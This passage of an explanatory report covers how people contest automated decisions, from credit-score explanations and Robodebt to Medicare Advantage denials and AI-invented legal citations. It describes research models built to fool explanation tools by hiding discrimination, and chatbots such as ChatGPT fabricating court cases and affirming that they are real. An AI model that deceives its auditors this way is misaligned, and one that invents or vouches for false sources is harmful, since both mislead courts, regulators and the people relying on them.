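If the lender shows her the full formula with her own figures filled in, she can find all three. She could not find the wrong debt from the formula alone.

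A list of the two main factors would contain her income and her debt, which account for 30 points each. She might then check the debt, but she would not learn about the other two faults.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs, usually the smallest one, that would have produced a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 as a way to help people without disclosing how a model works. Our applicant is 12 points short and loses 3 points per €1,000 of debt, so the lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with €4,000 less debt. This gives her something to aim for, but she might sell her car to pay off €4,000 when a letter correcting the record would have been enough. If the lender instead writes "€6,000 of debt instead of €10,000", she will see at once that its record of her debt is wrong.

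| Explanation | Error in her data | Unlawful factor | Bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula with her figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two main factors | Only a hint | No | No |
| Counterfactual about debt | Only if it states the recorded debt | No | No |

The lender also chooses which counterfactual to give. An extra €1,200 of monthly income would also have changed the decision. Birthplace would never appear in a counterfactual that changes one factor at a time, because removing its 8-point penalty only raises her score to 46, which is still too low. The penalty still harms her, and removing it would change the decision for someone who scored 44.

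A counterfactual alone would therefore be a poor way to comply with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the CJEU also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the agency used. A better answer would list all four factors with the points for each. The applicant can separately request a copy of her data to check for mistakes.

Real credit-scoring models are harder to understand. A formula with hundreds of variables would mean little to most applicants, and even an expert might not notice that a postcode was standing in for ethnicity. Finding that out requires comparing results across many applicants, which a regulator can do but a single applicant cannot.

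### Whether human review helps

Human intervention is one of the main safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender can also have an employee review the software's output from the start, hoping to avoid the article altogether. Both uses assume people are good at catching a machine's mistakes.

The legal scholar Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight they require. Worse, he argues, the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed software and to shift responsibility for its failures onto front-line staff. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit its case to public review.

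An experiment for the Commission's Joint Research Centre supports him. Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending and hiring decisions with an AI system's recommendations. The participants followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

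Reviewers who do overrule the software can also make things worse. In Kentucky, Albright (2019) found that judges overruled a lenient bail recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk score. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found across 106 experiments that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than that when the person was better than the AI, and worse when the AI was better.

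But there is also good evidence that people can catch wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information, including what the caller had told them, and could notice when a score did not fit it.

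This suggests that a review after a complaint could work better than routine sign-off. An employee who sees only the applicant's score of 38 has little reason to doubt it, but proof that the applicant repaid €5,000 would provide one. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested complaints about credit scores.

The reviewer also needs the right tools. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, warns against too much and too little trust in AI, and distinguishes between rejecting a decision, modifying it, and changing the data or rules behind it for that case. The last option is the most useful for our applicant, because the employee can enter €5,000 of debt and see the score rise to 53. An employee who can only approve or reject the decision has to guess how much the error affected the score.

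### The case against the right

A large lender can afford to review contested decisions. Suppose it refuses 100,000 applications a year, 2% of those applicants contest the decision, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 1,000 hours, or about seven months' work for one employee. Litigation is much slower. OQ complained to the Hessian authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. Few people would spend five years contesting a refused loan, so the right to contest depends on quick and cheap reviews by the companies themselves.

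Errors in credit reports are common enough to justify some expense. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, about one in five consumers had an error that a credit agency corrected after they disputed it. For about one in twenty, the errors were serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. European records may be more or less accurate.

Lenders also worry that applicants will game their scores, though in the example applicants could easily manipulate only the number of quotes. SCHUFA seems less worried than it used to be. In 2025 it announced a new score based on twelve criteria, with points that consumers can add up themselves.

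More seriously, an explanation may not reflect the model. Some popular tools explain a model by making small changes to the inputs and measuring how the output changes. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated by race or gender in real cases but did not discriminate on the slightly unnatural inputs these tools generate. The tools then attributed the decisions to harmless factors. An applicant could not detect this, but a court or authority with access to the model might, by running it on real cases. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin offers a simpler remedy. She recommends making decisions of this kind with models that people can read directly, which need no separate explanation, and argues that these models are often just as accurate.

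The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend the right to contest automated decisions in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They argue that an explanation is not enough if people cannot act on it, and that being able to challenge a decision matters for dignity as well as accuracy. They answer the objection that companies cannot handle so many disputes by pointing to American credit card issuers, which have had to investigate billing complaints since the 1970s. The issuer must resolve a dispute within 90 days and may not collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The GDPR sets no comparable procedure, and Kaminski and Urban warn that vague rights leave companies to design the process to suit themselves.

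They also expect individual challenges to improve the whole system, but that depends on what happens after a complaint succeeds. If the lender corrects our applicant's recorded debt and grants the loan, she has no reason to pursue the complaint further, and the deductions for birthplace and quotes will still apply to the next applicant. To remove those deductions, a regulator would have to examine the formula or the lender would have to look for patterns in its complaints.

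## Australia's automated benefit debts

The Australian government ran an automated benefit debt scheme, known as Robodebt, from July 2015 to November 2019. When someone successfully disputed a debt, officials corrected that debt but kept using the rule that had produced it.

### How the scheme worked

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the agency that pays them. The tax office holds employers' figures, which often cover a whole year. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the federal judge Murphy (2021) describes how the software spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights in the period, a step called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, Centrelink sent a letter asking the person to confirm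 or correct their income by a deadline. If the person sent nothing, or too little, the software assumed they had earned the averaged amount every fortnight and issued a debt notice. The government could take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts, and also used private debt collectors.

Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits while out of work for the other half. Her employer keeps her on the books throughout, so the software averages her A$13,000 of earnings over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 each. She truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, so the software treats A$500 as undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 (a simplified rule), it calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight and bills her A$2,600, although she owes nothing. The average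 also understates her income in the months she worked, but she claimed no benefits then, so nothing offsets the false debt.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Carney (2026) writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that government departments already held data showing that many recipients' earnings varied. Carney, a law professor, is not a neutral observer because he ruled against the scheme in 2017 as a tribunal member.

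The scheme also reversed the burden of proof by leaving recipients to disprove their debts. The government needs evidence that a debt exists before it can demand payment, and a yearly average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The casual worker would have to show that she earned nothing in 13 particular fortnights, perhaps with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. If she had moved house and never saw the letter, her failure to reply would count against her.

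Robodebt's software divided and compared numbers and sent letters, without any machine learning. Carney describes it as little more than an existing data-matching process without the human investigators. Like some simple credit scorecards, it might not count as AI under the EU's AI Act. It is still a good test of appeals, because the number of decisions and the burden of proof matter just as much when a learned model makes the mistake. If anything, Robodebt should have been an easy case, because people could check the error with a calculator.

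Carney contrasts 20,000 debts a year under the manual process with 20,000 a week under Robodebt. Robodebt cannot have run at that rate for long, because it would have produced all the scheme's debts in about 40 weeks. Its average over the whole period was closer to 3,500 a week, still about nine times the manual rate.

Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney cites figures from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, which counted more people (526,000) but a similar total (A$1.751 billion across 794,000 debts).

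### How challenges fared

A recipient who disputed a debt had to go through two rounds of review inside the department, the first by the original decision-maker and the second by a review officer, although the law required only the second. She could then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but only if the department had made a formal final decision. Carney writes that the department deliberately refused or delayed such decisions.

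About one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. Appeals are rare elsewhere too, including in American health insurance. Nobody knows how many people lost at internal review or gave up there, because the department did not tag Robodebt cases in its records.

Those who did reach the tribunal often won. Murphy counted about 29 decisions rejecting averaging by the end of May 2017, and Carney puts the eventual total at around 210. But the tribunal only stood in for the original official and remade that one decision. Its ruling could cancel the debt under review but did not bind the department in other cases.

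The government appealed none of the 210 rulings. First-tier hearings were private and the reasons unpublished, but an appeal would have taken the case to a second tier that sat in public. According to Carney, the royal commission found that the department avoided appeals so that it would not have to apply an adverse ruling to the whole scheme. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in these decisions.

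Some officials may not have known what the tribunal had decided. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports testimony from the manager of the department's appeals branch. She said that she had not read a key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. This excuse is weak, because the workload comes to about 33 decisions per employee per year.

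The scheme ended only when a case reached a court. On 27 November 2019, in the test case *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid. The court's order concerned one person's debt, but it was public and rested on a point of law that applied to all the others. In 2020 the government promised to refund everyone who had paid such a debt and cancelled the unpaid debts.

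Days before that concession, the law firm Gordon Legal had started a class action. The parties settled a year later, on the first day of the trial, and Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. The government paid A$112 million on top of the refunds, divided as if it were interest on the money it had wrongly held. Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful.

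The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the class's lawyers had never seen. In late 2014, government lawyers had warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal sent to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would not change how they assessed income.

Two members of the class used the new evidence to challenge the settlement. In June 2026 another federal judge set aside the orders approving it and approved a new settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The government did not admit liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

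People who had repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving a loss. Most others whose debts came from averaging can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them, and anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. About 116,000 people have registered. Services Australia expects payments for individually assessed claims to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

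The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead it had to give back what it had collected and pay up to A$660 million more under the two settlements.

### Correcting a decision and correcting a rule

An individual appeal corrects one decision, but Robodebt used a faulty rule to calculate all the debts. If one debt in 2,000 reaches a tribunal and every appellant wins, the tribunal corrects about 400 of 794,000 debts. Even with ten times as many appeals, about 790,000 debts would still stand. Some people with these debts had been overpaid, as the government argued in the class action, but it could not identify them from averaged income.

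A right of appeal therefore needs to come with a duty to act beyond the individual case. When a tribunal finds a fault in the rule, not just in the facts of one case, the agency should stop applying the rule, stop collecting the debts it has produced, and then recheck all similar decisions without waiting for people to complain. Murphy thought, more modestly, that the government should have either heeded the tribunal's decisions or appealed them so that a court could settle the question.

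The royal commission did not recommend such a duty either. It proposed that the agency generally not pursue a debt while the recipient disputes it, and that significant tribunal rulings should reach senior officials. The first measure would not help people who never dispute their debts, and the second would help them only if those officials chose to act.

Rechecking decisions also requires good records. To find the Robodebt cases that had gone to the tribunal, staff had to search debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. If the department had recorded the provenance of each debt, including which rule produced it, it could have found everyone affected with a database search.

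### Could one ruling freeze a lawful programme?

Tribunal members make mistakes too, and a duty to suspend could let a single bad ruling halt a lawful programme. A large programme would almost certainly face such a ruling. If members wrongly reject a lawful rule in 5% of cases, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection in 100 cases is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

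Acting on a pattern of rulings would be better. If about 400 Robodebt cases reached the tribunal, a 5% rate of tribunal error would explain around 20 rulings against averaging, but not 210. Alternatively, the law could require the agency to either appeal within a month of the first ruling against a rule or suspend the rule. A lawful programme could then continue during the appeal, but the agency could no longer ignore the ruling.

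The harm from pausing a programme depends on what the programme does. Robodebt collected roughly A$170 million a year, so a three-month pause would have delayed about A$43 million. At 4% annual interest, this would have cost the government about A$430,000, plus any losses from debts that became harder to collect. Recipients would have kept their money in the meantime, so halting a debt-collection scheme is fairly safe. Halting a scheme that pays benefits could leave people with nothing to live on, so an agency that finds a fault in such a scheme should usually keep paying while it rechecks.

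Governments may also refuse to fix a rule because the programme is so large. Payments under Britain's Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can rise or fall sharply when someone's payday shifts, because the system counts wages when they are paid, not when they are earned. Carney reports that the government refused to change this after adverse findings, successfully arguing that a rebuild would cost too much.

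Australia has since shown that an agency can pause debt recovery when a possible error is found. In 2024 a senior tribunal panel found an apparent error in how the department had assigned a person's income to fortnights. According to Carney, the department suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly.

### What Australia has changed

A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It can publish anonymised reasons from its private hearings, and its president can send important cases to a senior panel whose rulings most other members must take into account. The president must also report systemic problems to ministers, departments and a revived advisory body, the Administrative Review Council. A department then has three months to report what it has done, but Carney notes that nothing guarantees it will fix the problem.

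The early results are mixed. The president's first referral concerned the 2024 ruling on income, and the council declined to hold an inquiry. The tribunal also failed to detect that, from April 2022, automated penalties for jobseekers no longer matched the law. The responsible department eventually paused some of the penalties itself.

Since 2025, officials have had a legal duty to assist the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office had doubted that Robodebt was legal but left those doubts out of its reports. From 10 December 2026, another law will require organisations to state in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people. They will not have to explain how the programs work.

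Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The royal commission recommended that the government consider one, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and rules that outside experts could examine. It also suggested a body to audit automated systems. The Australian Government said it accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, although the commission's list has 57. It rejected the commission's proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, and that secrecy could hide how a future scheme works. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* sought views on a legal framework in November 2024, and in July 2026 the government was still promising to develop one.

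Kate Chaney's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026), by a member of the Australian parliament, warns that new automated tools in aged care and disability support leave people little power to override the computer. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) adds that reviewers, even at the tribunal, can only order the system to assess the person again. If so, a person who challenges a faulty rule may get the same result again, whereas under Robodebt the tribunal could cancel the debt.

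## Appeals against denials of care in Medicare Advantage

Patients in Medicare Advantage appeal about one denial in nine, and they usually win. Appeals are far more common than under Robodebt, where about one debt in 2,000 reached a tribunal, but more than 3 million denials a year still go unchallenged.

Medicare is the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 or over and some younger people with disabilities. More than half of its members now choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member to cover their care. The insurer therefore saves money when it refuses a treatment, whether or not the patient needs it.

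### How insurers decide and how patients appeal

The doctor usually needs the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before providing expensive care. The doctor sends a request with medical records, and the insurer or a contractor checks it against Medicare's coverage rules. Since 2024, insurers may not apply stricter criteria than traditional Medicare does. They can approve part of a request, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions. A doctor or other suitable health professional must review any denial made on medical grounds.

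Software can check that the paperwork is complete, approve simple requests at once and send the rest to staff. It can also predict how much care a patient will need. The best-known example, nH Predict, made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, does this for patients leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients.

A patient whose request is refused first asks the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer upholds its denial, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. After that, she can appeal to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court. If the insurer is ending care that has already begun, she starts instead with an independent Quality Improvement Organization, which can review the case twice before it goes to a judge.

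### What a reversal rate can prove

KFF, a health-policy research organisation, published the latest overall figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

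A reversal rate of four in five covers only the denials that patients appeal, so the share of all denials that are wrong could be lower or higher. Suppose an insurer denies 100 claims, patients appeal 10 and the insurer reverses 8. If every appeal is decided correctly, 8 denials were wrong, 2 were right and the other 90 are unknown. The share of wrong denials could then be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

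The same calculation can be done for care after a hospital stay, using June 2024 figures from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers nursing facilities, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises the inspector general's findings on rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals.

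| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

The share of all denials overturned on appeal, which is the proven minimum share that were wrong, is similar for nursing-facility care and the other two kinds of post-hospital care. Appealed nursing-facility denials are reversed at more than twice the rate of the others, but patients appeal them less often.

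Even the minimum counts every reversed denial as wrong, though sometimes the doctor has simply supplied a missing document. KFF also suggests that insurers may reverse a denial to keep the case from the independent reviewer, since losing there hurts the quality ratings Medicare publishes. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Whether its first decisions were very poor or it gave way to almost anyone who asked, many patients who went without care could probably have got it by appealing.

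A random audit would narrow the range. If independent doctors reviewed 400 randomly chosen denials that nobody had appealed and found 60 of them wrong, the error rate would be 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. In the example of 100 claims, 13 or 14 of the 90 denials whose correctness is unknown would then be wrong. Adding the 8 reversals gives about 22 wrong denials in 100, with a plausible range of 18 to 25. An audit could also test whether insurers have good reasons for denying 40% of nursing-home residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% for everyone else.

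The inspector general has done something close to this. Its expert reviewers examined 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019 and judged 13% of them to be errors, according to APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association. Patients appealed 7.5% of denials that year and won just over 80% of the time, so appeals reversed about 6% of all denials. If all of those were errors, another 7% of denials were wrong but stood, and appeals would have corrected a little under half of the mistakes. The estimate is rough, because the sample was small and an appeal can bring in evidence that the reviewers never saw. But it suggests that the error rate across all denials was far below 80%, and that the people who appealed had much stronger cases than those who didn't.

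### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In November 2023, families of UnitedHealth members sued the company over nH Predict. They allege that it used the tool in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying for care, and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from the tool's estimates. UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its Optum division told Becker's that the tool is a guide for families and care providers and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

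News stories often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the complaint, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. In HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a critic of the industry notes that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the same complaint. With so few appeals, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%.

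The families also allege that UnitedHealth made appeals pointless. They claim that when a patient won, the company soon sent another denial, and that when a case neared the last level of appeal, the company paid so that no court could hear it. Medicare patients must normally finish the appeals process before suing. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota waived this requirement in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), because the alleged tactics would make finishing the process virtually impossible and some patients had suffered harm that later payment could not undo. The judge had to treat the allegations as true at that stage, so the decision was not a finding that UnitedHealth had used these tactics.

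Federal law displaced five of the seven claims. The two surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on a sentence in UnitedHealth's insurance documents stating that its clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions.

In March 2026, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on why it developed nH Predict, whether it intended the tool to replace doctors' judgement, and how much it expected to save. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing is suggestive, but the company changed contractor and software at the same time, so the rise cannot be attributed to the algorithm.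 The court left open whether nH Predict decides coverage at all.

A magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add a new defence on 1 September, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The defence, the filed-rate doctrine, bars damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Both dates may now be later, since the judge also told the parties to propose new deadlines.

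### Who appeals

There is little evidence on why people accept a denial. *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, by the billing company Sunknowledge, cites a KFF survey in which many people did not know how to appeal. Illness and lack of time must matter too. Someone about to leave hospital needs a bed that week, and a denial already delays post-hospital care by five or six days on average.

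The cost of care seems to affect how often patients and their doctors appeal. They appeal most often over long-term care hospitals, where an average stay costs traditional Medicare $43,000, less often over rehabilitation at $24,000, and least often over nursing facilities at $16,000. The pattern could also reflect how ill the patients are, or which hospitals have staff who handle appeals. The share of denials appealed also varies widely by insurer, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Insurers report totals for each contract, so we cannot tell from the public figures whether poorer or less educated patients appeal less.

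### What the proposed remedies would cost

Automatic review would help people who never appeal. Medicare Advantage already has it at the second level of appeal, but only for patients who have asked the insurer to reconsider. Having an independent clinician spend half an hour on each of the 4.1 million denials, at $150 an hour, would cost about $300 million a year, or $9 per member. Starting with nursing-facility denials would be cheaper and, judging by the minimums in the table, would probably catch more errors per review.

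Deadlines cost less but can lead to avoidable denials. Since January 2026, insurers have had 7 days instead of 14 to answer a standard request. An insurer that runs short of time may deny a request over a missing document that it could have obtained with a phone call.

Letting care continue during an appeal matters most when an interruption does lasting harm. Eldridge could have received back pay for the disability benefits he lost, but a later payment can't undo a broken hip in a patient who went home too early. Suppose a nursing facility costs $600 a day, an appeal takes three days, and one denial in five is wrong. The insurer then pays $1,800 per appeal, of which $1,440 on average goes to care that patients didn't need. Because only one in five interruptions would be wrongful, the rule is worth having if a wrongful interruption does more than $7,200 of harm on average. However, more patients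 would appeal just to get the extra days, which would lower the share of wrong denials among the appeals.

Requiring a clinician's signature is the most popular remedy and may be the weakest, since reviewers tend to defer to software. Targets may also leave them little room to overrule it. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection.

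Members of Congress have also proposed penalising insurers whose denials are reversed too often. An insurer could avoid the penalty by making better decisions, but also by rejecting more appeals or discouraging people from filing them.

Insurers argue that automation mostly speeds up approvals. They approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024, and checking those by hand would take about 8 million hours at ten minutes each. California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six Year High* quotes a CVS spokesman as telling The Epoch Times that the company approves over 95% of eligible requests within 24 hours, many of them instantly. This is a good argument for letting software approve care, but a much weaker one for letting it recommend denials, because a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment.

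### The federal pilot and state laws

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation before January 2026, when the government began testing it with AI in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), is due to run for six years and covers services that officials consider prone to fraud or overuse, such as spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Six technology companies review the requests, and a licensed clinician must confirm any recommendation not to pay. Providers can skip prior authorisation, but they then face a review after treatment and before Medicare pays.

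HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they'll lose* (2026) explains that the companies receive a share of the savings from denied claims, though Medicare will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. Penalising high appeal rates is a poor approach because a company can lower its rate by making appeals harder. It would be better to base penalties on random audits of denials.

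In the first six months, spinal injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to states outside the pilot. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) quotes Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, as saying they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the extra paperwork.

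TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months of the launch, Medicare officials had asked at least four of the six companies for information or plans to correct problems, including delays and technical failures. These details come from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing. A House committee voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026), but over the summer Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end the pilot. Officials plan to add more services to it.

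Several states restrict private insurers' use of AI in decisions about care. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. A Texas law passed the same year bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part, and Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial personally since July 2026. But these laws probably do little for members of Medicare Advantage, because federal standards override state laws on their plans, except those on licensing and solvency. Most of the claims against UnitedHealth were dismissed because of this federal override.

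### When both sides use AI

Patients can now use a chatbot to draft an appeal based on the denial letter and their medical records. This removes much of the work that discourages people from appealing, so more of them should do so. If half of all denials led to an appeal, insurers would receive about 2 million appeals a year, more than four times as many as in 2024.

If more patients appealed, the reversal rate would probably fall even though more patients would get their care. In the earlier example of 100 denials, suppose 50 patients appeal instead of 10. If 15% of the 40 new appeals deserve to succeed, insurers reverse 14 denials instead of 8, but the reversal rate drops from 80% to 28%. A regulator watching only that rate might conclude that insurers had become more careful, even though their first decisions had not changed.

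Easier appeals could also make insurers more careful, because a wrong denial saves them money only if it stands. If patients challenge four in five wrong denials instead of one in five, the insurer keeps the savings from only one instead of four, and has many more appeals to process.

Insurers will be tempted to use AI to answer the extra letters. That could work well for factual disputes. For example, if an appeal cites a therapist's note that the patient cannot climb stairs, the insurer's software could find the note and approve her stay. It would work badly if the same software recommended the denial and decided the appeal, because it would be likely to repeat its mistake. Patients' chatbots can also make mistakes, such as describing a fall that never happened, and a reviewer who notices may stop believing the true parts of the letter.

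## Invented court citations and the disclosure of uncertainty

Nobody knows how often a patient's chatbot invents a fall in a letter to an insurer, because those letters are private. Court filings are mostly public, and the other side has every reason to check them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by generative AI, usually citations to cases that do not exist. He had found 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

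AI researchers call such inventions hallucinations. They do damage because they look just like correct answers. If the chatbots had marked their doubtful citations, users would have known which ones to look up first.

### From one fine to 2,334 cases

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued an airline over an injury on a flight, and his lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, Mata's lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it had said yes. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the citations.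 He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. A watermark could have shown that ChatGPT wrote the brief, but it would not have shown that *Varghese* was invented.

Courts have responded unevenly since then. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. It contained seven false or misrepresented quotations. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a Californian lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. UNC Law Library's *Handling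 Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

Fines probably do little to deter people who represent themselves. They are unlikely to follow news about sanctions, and many use a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer. About 60% of the American cases involve such litigants, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

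It is harder to say whether the problem is growing. The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Legal Reader says cases are accelerating in American courts, because the first half of 2026 brought 574, more than all of 2025. But Robert's worldwide figures for 2026 fall from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The two accounts are compatible if the problem peaked early in 2026.

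The fall may look steeper than it is, since Charlotin keeps finding old decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390 decisions, of which 944 are from before 2026. Only 690 of those 944 were in the database in mid-December 2025, so he must have added about 250 later. He will probably add more decisions to the recent quarters too.

Charlotin credits better models for the decline and does not consider hallucinations a major problem. The figure of 2,334 is tiny compared with the tens of millions of cases that American courts receive each year, but it is a minimum. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges do not mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search.

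### Sources that don't exist and sources that don't help

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, or because a real source does not support the claim. Software can reliably catch only the first fault, so somebody has to read the case to find out whether it supports the point. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that anyone can look up a citation for free on CourtListener, a site run by the non-profit Free Law Project, and that developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations.

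LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, analysed 3,609 errors from court cases. Invented citations made up 53%, misdescriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. These percentages cover only the errors that courts caught. An invented case is much easier to catch than a misdescribed one, so misdescriptions probably make up more than 26% of all errors.

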